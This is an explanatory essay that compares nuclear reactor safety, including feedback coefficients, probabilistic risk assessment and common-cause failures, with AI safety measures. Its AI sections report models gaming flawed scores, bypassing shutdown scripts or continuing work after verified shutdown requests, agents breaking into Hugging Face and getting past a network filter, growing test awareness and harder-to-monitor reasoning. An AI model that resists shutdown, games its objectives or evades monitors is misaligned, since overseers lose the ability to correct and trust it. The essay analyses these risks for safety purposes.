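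At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the control rods stopped the chain reaction within seconds of the first fault. But a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down when the earthquake struck. Less than an hour later, the tsunami knocked out most of the backup electricity for cooling them, and all three cores melted over the following days.

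EBR-II's designers had dealt with decay heat separately. Its core sat in a large pool of sodium that could absorb the heat, and the sodium kept circulating without pumps because hot liquid rises.

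## AI designs and rules meant to limit themselves

EBR-II shut itself down because its heat lowered k. An AI counterpart would be a property that makes dangerous behaviour rarer as a model becomes more capable or does more work, without anyone having to notice a problem or decide to act. A filter that stops the same share of harmful actions however capable the model becomes has a coefficient of zero by this standard. A rule requiring a company to stop training at a certain point isn't this kind of feedback, because somebody has to apply it.

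### Quantilizers

Developers often train an AI agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, by rewarding it according to a score. The score usually leaves out some of what they care about, and a strong optimiser may find actions that score well for the wrong reasons. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program trained on a boat-racing game that kept going round in a small circle, hitting the same boost, and never finished the race.

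The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one. It starts with a trusted distribution, such as the probability of each action a person might take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among those in proportion to their original probabilities.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to bring the total back to 1. The actions it discards get zero. (An action on the boundary gets part of its share.) For every action, therefore,

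Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that the score leaves out, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If a person would take a disastrous action one time in a million, the quantilizer would take it at most one time in 10,000.

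If this disastrous action also has the highest score, an optimiser that draws ten options from the trusted distribution and takes the best will choose it about once in 100,000 times, and one that draws a million will choose it 63% of the time. More search makes the optimiser more dangerous, but the quantilizer's limit stays at one in 10,000. This limit therefore has a coefficient of about zero, and is more like the cap on how much reactivity anyone could insert into a TRIGA than the feedback in the fuel. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

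The proof assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harmful. If half of a person's likely actions had hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half had hidden harms of the same size, the average hidden effect would be zero, but the top 1% of actions by score might all be harmful. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

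The bound also covers only one choice. If the quantilizer chooses each step separately, every step of a harmful plan can become 100 times as likely, and a three-step plan can become a million times as likely. MIRI concedes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing a whole plan at once would avoid the compounding, but someone would have to supply a trusted distribution of whole plans.

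*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. The obvious source is a model that predicts what people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a related restraint, in which developers train a language model with rewards but penalise it for straying too far from an earlier version that only made predictions. They proved that the penalty can stop working for an advanced agent if the earlier version is a Bayesian predictor, which gives some probability to many explanations of the data. Such a predictor can't rule out odd behaviour in situations where it hasn't seen people act, so the agent can behave oddly there with little penalty. Quantilizers have a similar weakness. If a person would never take some action but the predictor gives it a chance of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take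 it one time in 100. Cohen and colleagues think today's systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but their experiment with a language model suggested it could matter in practice.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a jointed figure was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards, and the full optimiser leaned until it fell over. In another, the optimiser kept a pinball trapped between two bumpers. Judged by what Carey wanted, quantilizers trained on recorded human play did better than the optimisers at all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two, including pinball, the one task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

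An agent that optimises less strongly also gets less done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that the added safety won't be worth this loss, because weaker optimisation restricts all of an agent's planning, harmless or not. It is more favourable to training that ignores consequences beyond a set time, and cites experiments in which this prevented some multi-step cheating by language models.

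A quantilizer might also hand its task to a full optimiser. MIRI argues that it will avoid doing so if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That condition may hold for most work, but it hardly holds for AI research, where building stronger optimisers is a normal part of the job.

### Agents indifferent to shutdown

An agent with a goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. The more capable it is, the better it may be at preventing them, so an off switch could become less reliable just as it becomes more important. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good short run to a bad short one, but would have no preference between a short run and a long one. Thornley proves that, given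 some further conditions, the agent makes its decisions without regard to how likely each length is. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, designed a reward to produce this indifference. The agent does what looks like the same task 32 times, and the reward for a run of a given length shrinks each time the agent chooses that length. The agent gets the most reward by varying the length of its runs and doing as well as it can within each length.

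Cullen and colleagues used this reward to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on new multiple-choice questions. In these, a model could make early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower score no matter when shutdown happened. The average probability of making this trade fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Before training, it was the most likely choice on more than half of the questions, and afterwards on 1% or fewer. The change is large and in the predicted direction, but the theory requires an agent that never makes this trade. Cullen and colleagues also accept that small models answering written questions are very different from an agent that could influence its own shutdown.

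In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that indifferent agents give up too much reward. Suppose an agent can collect 2 points in a short run, or press a button that lengthens the run and collect 4. A fully indifferent agent presses the button half the time and averages 3. If the long run were worth 100 points, it would still press the button only half the time and average 51. Cullen and colleagues found their game-playing agents 11% to 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, but they compared each run with the best possible result for the length the agent had chosen, which leaves out the loss Thorstad describes. Thornley argues that indifferent agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, and the team plans to test this.

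Thorstad also doubts that shutdown resistance is common enough to justify the drawbacks. He discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models bypassed a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for two of them, but only to 72% for the third, Grok 4.

The largest recent test gives him some support. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check whether each request came from an authorised operator. Across three kinds of work, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B, while the frontier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Resistance did not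 rise with capability in this test. However, some models kept working after confirming that a request was genuine, and gave finishing the job as their reason.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. But ignoring an unsigned request isn't always wrong. When Biyani and colleagues hid 32 fake requests in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them and Fable 5 stopped for one.

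Someone would still have to decide to shut down even a perfectly indifferent agent, so indifference is not negative feedback. Its role would be roughly that of the RBMK's redesigned control rods, which kept the shutdown system from adding to the danger. Indifference also might not extend to other systems that the agent creates. A defender of the proposal conceded this in the online discussion of the paper, but argued that an indifferent agent would make no extra effort to create such systems secretly, so people would probably notice.

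### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build systems that pursue no goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a design, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for ordinary AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was above a limit that people had set.

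Bengio and colleagues claim that such a system would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. They reason that its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and that extra computing power brings the system closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception as companies train them with more compute. If they are right, Scientist AI would have a truly negative coefficient, because added computing power would make it less dangerous as well as more capable. However, the case for it is theoretical, since the 2025 paper sets out a research plan and argues for it without equations.

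A serious difficulty is that people can turn a good predictor into an agent. Someone could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The plan includes precautions against goals emerging inside the system. For example, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist, so that it couldn't make a forecast come true by announcing it. That would not stop an outsider from building such a loop around the system. Bengio and colleagues also hope that Scientist AI will speed up science and help people build superintelligent AI more safely, but a tool that good at research could raise the k of AI research.

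An agent may search for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. More computing power would improve both the guardrail's estimates and the agent's search, and nothing in the design ensures that the guardrail improves faster. Bengio co-wrote a 2024 paper with Cohen and colleagues which found that a predictor can be an unreliable restraint on a strong agent.

### Rules that people carry out

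AI companies mostly rely on rules instead, and these work like control rods that an operator has to insert. Typically, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic also used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

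One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may overtake it. But the new condition weakens the rule most when the race is closest, which is probably also when companies are moving fastest.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

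On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models and on any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop even when stopping hurts it considerably. But they relied on people to discover what the agents had done, and the company that wanted the models decided when to stop and when to start again. In July, discovery alone took a week after the attack ended, whereas at EBR-II nobody had to diagnose anything.

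Other proposals would slow the whole industry. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. According to Olson (2026), *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked later that month for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research and for governments to have more visibility into it. They fear that a year's worth of advances could arrive within weeks, leaving little time to react.

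A cap on pace looks more like negative feedback than a pause does, because it restrains a company more the faster the company tries to go. But someone has to measure the pace, and METR's interval for Anthropic's recent speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, was too wide for a regulator with the same data to tell whether the company was breaking a cap of 2. Governments could automate enforcement, for instance by having data centres supply less computing power as progress accelerates. That would resemble a reactor's automatic safety rods, which work well unless someone disconnects them, as the staff did at EBR-II.

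### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

Steam in the RBMK reactor raised reactivity just when reactivity needed to fall. Some AI safeguards may have a similar flaw, because a more capable model can do more to defeat them.

Flawed scores are the clearest case. The imaginary optimiser above went from choosing the disaster once in 100,000 times to choosing it 63% of the time only because it searched more options. *Embedded Agency* discusses four versions of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimise for it. These versions tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. In the mildest, a high score is partly luck. In the last to appear, something actively manipulates the measure, which is hard to observe in weak systems. A score that works well for today's model therefore gives developers limited evidence that it will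 work for the next one.

Tests of behaviour can weaken too. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models' awareness of being tested, which was rising. If it keeps rising, test results will improve even if behaviour outside the laboratory doesn't. Biyani and colleagues tried to limit the problem by building tests from recordings of real developers' conversations. Outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise these as tests than the versions built from standard benchmarks. That helps for now, but a stronger model may notice clues that the judges missed.

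Developers can also look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This safeguard has weakened in at least one important case, since OpenAI said in 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. The loss matters more as models become more aware that they are being tested, because researchers found much of the evidence for that awareness in written reasoning.

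Yudkowsky has compared the difficulty to running a reactor that can fake its own indicator lights. Chernobyl's operators had a slow instrument for counting their rods, but the core could not falsify its readings. Current evidence about AI does not fully support the comparison. A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results even if the model has no plan to deceive. Some of the strongest models also resisted least in the shutdown tests, though those tests can't rule out that some models recognised them.

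### Costs and diminishing returns

Some constraints on AI development exist without anyone designing or imposing them. Hinton and his co-authors mention limits on computing power, difficulties in automating research, long training runs and diminishing returns, any of which could prevent the explosion they warn about.

Cost is a less reliable limit on AI development than it appears. If each new model costs more than the last but also earns more, the revenue can fund a still more expensive successor.

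Diminishing returns to research are the closest match to a reactor's negative coefficient, because they grow as research advances and no company can remove them. On Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r, they would be too weak to prevent acceleration at first but strong enough to stop it later, much as the RBMK was unstable at low power and steadier at high power.

General Atomics designed the TRIGA reactor's fuel to end a power surge before it did any damage. But nobody has chosen the point at which AI research slows down, and that point could easily come after models have become capable of doing great harm.

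## How probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of core damage

Feedback can stop a chain reaction but can't remove decay heat, so most power reactors depend on pumps, valves, generators and people to keep the fuel cool after a shutdown. All of these occasionally fail. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often such failures will combine to damage the core. They can apply it to accidents that have never happened because they build the estimate from smaller failures that have already occurred.

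### From three questions to a frequency

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick broke risk down into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) describes how far different nuclear PRAs go in answering them. A Level 1 PRA stops at damage to the core. Level 2 adds the radioactive material that would escape from the containment building, and Level 3 adds injuries, deaths and costs. Most US plants have a Level 1 PRA with parts of Level 2. Its main result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the fuel. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

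Analysts begin with initiating events, such as a burst pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Some branches end with a cooled reactor and others with a damaged core. To find the chance that a particular system fails, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and runs backward to its possible causes. An "or" gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an "and" gate means all of them have to occur.

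As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. It has two backup diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails 3% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power

0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000045 times a year

or 4.5 times in 100,000 years. (In a real plant, both diesels can fail for one shared reason, which makes the true figure higher.)

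Losing all power doesn't damage the core immediately, so the event tree has another branch for whether the crew restores power in time. If they fail one time in ten, this sequence damages the core 4.5 times in a million years. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency.

Suppose each diesel's 3% consists of a 1% chance that the engine fails and a 2% chance that its cooling system does. Losing both diesels then has four minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that causes the outcome, but would not if any one of those failures were prevented.

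| Fault in diesel A | Fault in diesel B | Total power losses in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Engine | 0.5 |
| Engine | Cooling | 1 |
| Cooling | Engine | 1 |
| Cooling | Cooling | 2 |

Halving the rate of cooling faults would cut the total from 4.5 to 2, while halving the rate of engine faults would cut it only to 3.1. If the two repairs cost the same, the plant's operators should repair the cooling first.

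Adding 1% and 2% gives 3%, which is slightly above the exact answer of 2.98% because it counts the rare cases with both faults twice. That error is negligible, but in an earthquake the two faults might have chances of 50% and 60%. Adding those gives an impossible 110%, when the right answer for independent faults is 80%. *R&D Roadmap to Enhance Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* (Miller, Hess and Smith, 2020) describes this shortcut as a difficulty when analysts combine earthquakes and similar hazards with ordinary equipment failures.

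A real plant has about 20,000 safety components, according to the regulator's historian, Thomas Wellock, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023). A model can have millions of cut sets, so the software discards the least likely ones. Even so, a model of fires can take days to run.

### Failure rates, human error and uncertainty

Most failure rates come from tests and operating records. If diesels of one type fail in 30 of 1,000 attempts, 3% is a sensible estimate, and analysts revise it as new results come in. For equipment that seldom fails, they may borrow data from similar equipment in other industries or ask experienced engineers. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) defended such judgments by noting that the final odds in horse races match the results remarkably well over the long run. They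 were more cautious about failures that nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

Analysts also estimate how often people will make the mistakes that matter in each accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's background paper *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* lists training, procedures and the conditions the crew would face among the factors analysts consider. Analysts can't just multiply the chances of successive errors, because a crew that has misread the situation will probably get the next step wrong too. Two independent errors with a 1% chance each would both happen once in 10,000 times. If the crew made the second error in half the cases where it made the first, both would happen once in 200 times.

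To allow for this, analysts look for cut sets that contain several human errors and give each group of errors its own probability. They first have to set each error's probability to an artificial 10% or 100%, so that the software doesn't discard the combination as too unlikely. Miller and colleagues call the process labour-intensive and inefficient, and the probabilities substantially uncertain. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues in a critique it posted online in 2019 that risk studies assume far fewer mistakes than plant workers make.

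To account for uncertainty, analysts replace each input with a range of values, some more likely than others. A computer picks a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analysts in the diesel example are 90% sure that the 0.05 is right to within a factor of 2 and the 3% to within a factor of 3. Suppose also that the diesels are the same model and so share one unknown failure rate, which means any error in it counts twice. With lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for total power loss is 0.45 to 45 times in 100,000 years. The median is still 4.5, but the high values pull the mean up to about 12.

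### Safety before probabilities

Before probabilistic risk assessment, regulators asked designers to imagine the worst credible accidents, such as a large pipe break, and to build plants that could withstand them. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that they also relied on distance. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed keeping people out of a circle around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. For Hanford's 250-megawatt B Reactor, the radius was five miles. Some of the circles around Hanford's reactors extended beyond the site, even though it was large.

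General Electric, which ran Hanford by then, looked for another way to show that the reactors were safe. In 1953 its head of statistics there proposed estimating the chance of a disaster by examining the chain of small malfunctions and mistakes that would lead to it. This was close to the idea behind modern PRA, but the company found within eight months that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

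The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had no more success. Its 1957 report on severe accidents, WASH-740, estimated alarming consequences but gave no realistic probabilities, and some of the experts it consulted refused to offer a number. For an update in 1965, a contractor estimated that a reactor would have a catastrophic accident between once in 100 million years and once in 10¹⁶ years. The second figure is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC recognised that the estimates were far too optimistic and never published the update.

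Fault trees, which engineers had recently used in the Minuteman missile programme, gave the nuclear industry a better method. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update in 1970, the AEC refused to release it but promised a new report. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited the new study's leader, had doubted that probability methods were ready for such a study.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

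Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Rasmussen's team thought the most likely result of a melt was no deaths outside the plant. They put the chance of an accident at any of the 100 reactors killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteor striking a US population centre.

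People still confuse these figures. Astral Codex Ten reports that the head of the AEC told Congress in 1974 that the odds of a significant meltdown were less than one in a million. The published estimate for a core melt was 50 times that figure. WASH-1400 estimated that accidents were more frequent but less deadly than previously expected.

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included both critics and defenders of the report. The group judged the method sound and recommended using it more. They couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that the report's stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was much too small. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could show with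 much confidence that core melts were far rarer than the industry's short record could prove.

Lewis and colleagues were particularly scathing about how the study estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail, writing that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If all three failed on 1% of the occasions when one did, the figure would be one in a million. The study's team took these as lower and upper limits and used their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given a figure 500 times higher, and there was no good reason to prefer either.

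However, a poor calculation of one part doesn't show that the total was far off. When the reviewers considered an emergency shutdown system that had failed a test in Germany, they got a failure rate only four or five times the study's estimate for such systems. One failure is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest an error by a factor of 500. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a later and more favourable assessment by an industry contractor, concluded that WASH-1400's average risk was probably 12 times too high, but also that its error range was probably 13 times too narrow.

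The reviewers were also right about the study's scope. Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors and applied the results to a hundred, although many of those lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the chance of one type of melt tenfold. The team also considered fires and earthquakes minor risks. In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The crew improvised repairs and shut the reactors down safely. The fire led Lewis and colleagues to doubt that fires were a minor risk, but also to think the study overstated the chance of accidents because it didn't account for people's ability to improvise.

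In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for the study's executive summary. The commissioners said in a policy statement that they no longer regarded the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable, but they still supported wider use of PRA. The agency's lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) later circulated the statement. Newspapers reported the withdrawal as a rejection of the study.

### Three Mile Island and the return of PRA

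Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island accident supported one of the study's most useful findings. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. After a large break, the pressure drops and powerful low-pressure pumps can flood the core. During a small leak, the pressure can stay too high for those pumps, so the plant needs a different set that delivers less water. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island caused a small leak of this kind.

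The year before, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation paid too little attention to these risks. Rasmussen's study fell short of predicting the accident. His team had analysed a different make of reactor and had listed no sequence in which operators misread an instrument and so turned off pumps they needed. But they expected containment to hold back most of the radioactive material for some time after a melt, as it did at Three Mile Island.

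The NRC then paid for new research on fires, earthquakes and human error. In 1990 it published a study of five plants based on 15 more years of data. According to Bartel, the results resembled those of WASH-1400, though the plants looked somewhat safer. In 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using PRA more widely to supplement conservative design. In 1998 it issued guidance on using PRA to approve changes to plants.

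Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis group, said 40 years after the study that its frequencies were "more or less right" and that it had missed no important accident sequences. His assessment is generous, given how little weight the study gave to fires and earthquakes, but it is more credible because he had signed the most damaging review of the study.

### Ranking weaknesses and exposing assumptions

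Lewis and colleagues called PRA the best available guide to what matters for reactor safety, but warned against using its absolute numbers uncritically. Part of the reason is that errors can make the estimated total risk badly wrong without changing how the individual risks rank. If every fault rate in the diesel example were twice as high as the analysts thought, total power losses would be four times as frequent, but cooling faults would still be the first thing to fix. The ranking can still be wrong if the analysts leave out an accident or underestimate one fault much more than another.

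Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves, which allow water to flow only one way, contributed more than anything else to the chance of a core melt in the pressurised-water reactor they studied. The owners of the affected reactors had dealt with the problem by 1978. They could do this without knowing whether the true chance of a melt was one in 5,000 or one in 100,000.

US plants now use PRA to decide which equipment to inspect most closely and how long they can safely leave a pump out of service. Some also base training exercises on accidents in their models. Miller and colleagues cite industry figures showing that average core damage frequency fell tenfold over about 30 years, while plants produced a larger share of the electricity they could generate. The frequencies are estimates from the plants' own models, so some of the fall may reflect better modelling rather than safer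 plants.

Fukushima shows that a low estimate can badly mislead people who don't check its assumptions. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated a core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor-year. Its PRAs left out earthquakes and tsunamis, and their power-loss scenarios assumed that a reactor without electricity could get some from its neighbour. In March 2011, none of the three reactors that melted down could do so. A reviewer could have questioned both choices after reading a description of the model, but the final number didn't show them.

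## Random failures, shared failures and failures that are sought out

The same tsunami hit the reactors at Fukushima and the neighbouring reactors that were supposed to supply them with electricity. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent safeguards fail for one shared reason. A risk estimate that treats those safeguards as independent can be far too low even when every failure rate in it is correct. Attackers cause a different problem because they look for weaknesses that random failures would seldom expose.

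### Shared causes

In the diesel example, a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year and each backup diesel fails 3% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of each diesel's failures have a cause that disables every diesel at once, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake that a mechanic repeats on each engine. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.0015, which leaves 0.0285 for the failures each diesel has on its own. With two diesels, the plant loses all power

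0.05 × (0.0015 + 0.0285²) = 0.000116 times a year

or about 12 times in 100,000 years, instead of 4.5. Shared failures make up only a twentieth of each diesel's failures but cause about two thirds of the total power losses.

| Number of diesels | Total power losses in 100,000 years, all failures independent | The same, with 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 7.6 |
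| 4 | 0.004 | 7.5 |

A third diesel cuts the failure figure 33-fold if all failures are independent, but only 1.5-fold in the realistic case, where some are shared. Adding more diesels would never bring the realistic figure below 7.5. Halving the shared portion of failures, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the realistic figure for a two-diesel plant from 12 to 8, nearly as large a reduction as adding a third diesel.

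Engineers call the 5% a beta factor. They estimate it from the few records of components that failed together. The argument over the three control rods in WASH-1400 was about a number of this kind.

Different safety systems at Browns Ferry failed at once in 1975 because their cables ran close together. One candle flame disabled equipment that would otherwise hardly ever have broken down at the same time, including all the emergency core cooling at one reactor. At Fukushima Daiichi, only one of 13 emergency diesels kept supplying power after the tsunami. It stood on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Two other air-cooled diesels also escaped the water, but they depended on the same electrical room as the seawater-cooled ones, and the tsunami flooded the switchgear there that connected them to the reactors.

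### Why extra copies don't protect software

Two identical diesels usually break at different times because their parts wear differently. Software doesn't wear out, but if an input triggers a mistake in a program, every copy that receives that input fails in the same way. The beta factor of identical copies is therefore close to 100% for design faults. Extra copies still help if the computer running one of them breaks.

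Nuclear plants face this problem as they replace analogue controls with digital ones. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) groups components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design, since any of these can make them fail together. Two programs written by different teams may therefore still belong to the same group.

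A program can have a failure rate in a limited sense, if the inputs that expose its mistakes arrive at random. But the rate depends on both the program and how people use it, so a new use can change it suddenly. Very low rates are also nearly impossible to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that critical software often must meet reliability requirements at or beyond the limit of what anyone can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that the 1993 paper grew out of demands for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour.

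If a program fails at a steady rate, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−rate × T). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion per hour, testers need about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines would need 340 years, and strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever somebody changes the code.

One possible way to avoid shared failures is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job and use the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program for a simplified missile-defence decision. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

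In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They ran 48 working programs, written by various models in three programming languages, on the same million test cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of the cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The cause was often the same geometrical mistake. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

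Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once. Much of the improvement came from the 27 programs that never failed, because any group containing at least two of them was always right. Such groups account for 10,296 of the 11,844 that made no errors. Of the 7,000 groups with fewer than two of these programs, only 22% made no errors.

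### Attackers who look for the flaw

Suppose a plant has 1,000 possible paths to a serious accident, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a flaw that nobody has noticed. A random event that follows one of these paths meets a flaw once in 1,000 times. Someone who can check every path finds at least one flaw with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

If engineers make flaws ten times rarer, the chance that the random event hits one drops to one in 10,000, and the chance that the searcher finds one drops to about 9.5%. The repairs are well worth making, but the searcher is still hundreds of times more likely than the random event to hit a flaw.

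For sabotage, the NRC therefore gives plant owners a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers they must be able to defeat, instead of asking them to calculate how often attackers will come. The threat includes an armed assault, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and a cyberattack, and the details are secret. Mock attackers test the guards. This approach resembles the older practice of designing reactors for the worst credible accident. It avoids relying on a probability that nobody can estimate well, but officials have to decide how strong the imagined attackers should be, and a stronger group might still get through.

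PRA is still somewhat useful for analysing deliberate attacks. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a fault tree that starts from a successful attack on a plant and works back to causes such as a breached fence or a radicalised employee. The tree can show which combinations of defences an attacker has to beat. Problems arise when analysts assign fixed probabilities to the attacker's choices.

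In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued that attackers can study their options before acting and may know things the defender doesn't. Even well-calibrated experts can therefore give probabilities that differ from those the attackers act on, and decisions based on the experts' figures then leave the defender poorly hedged.

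Suppose a site has two gates, and analysts think an attacker has a 90% chance of choosing the north gate. An attack succeeds half the time at an unguarded gate, 10% of the time at a fully guarded one, and 30% of the time at either gate if the guards split up. The analysts would guard only the north gate, because the estimated risk is then 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50%, or 14%, compared with 30% if the guards split up. But an attacker who sees the guards will go to the south gate and succeed half the time.

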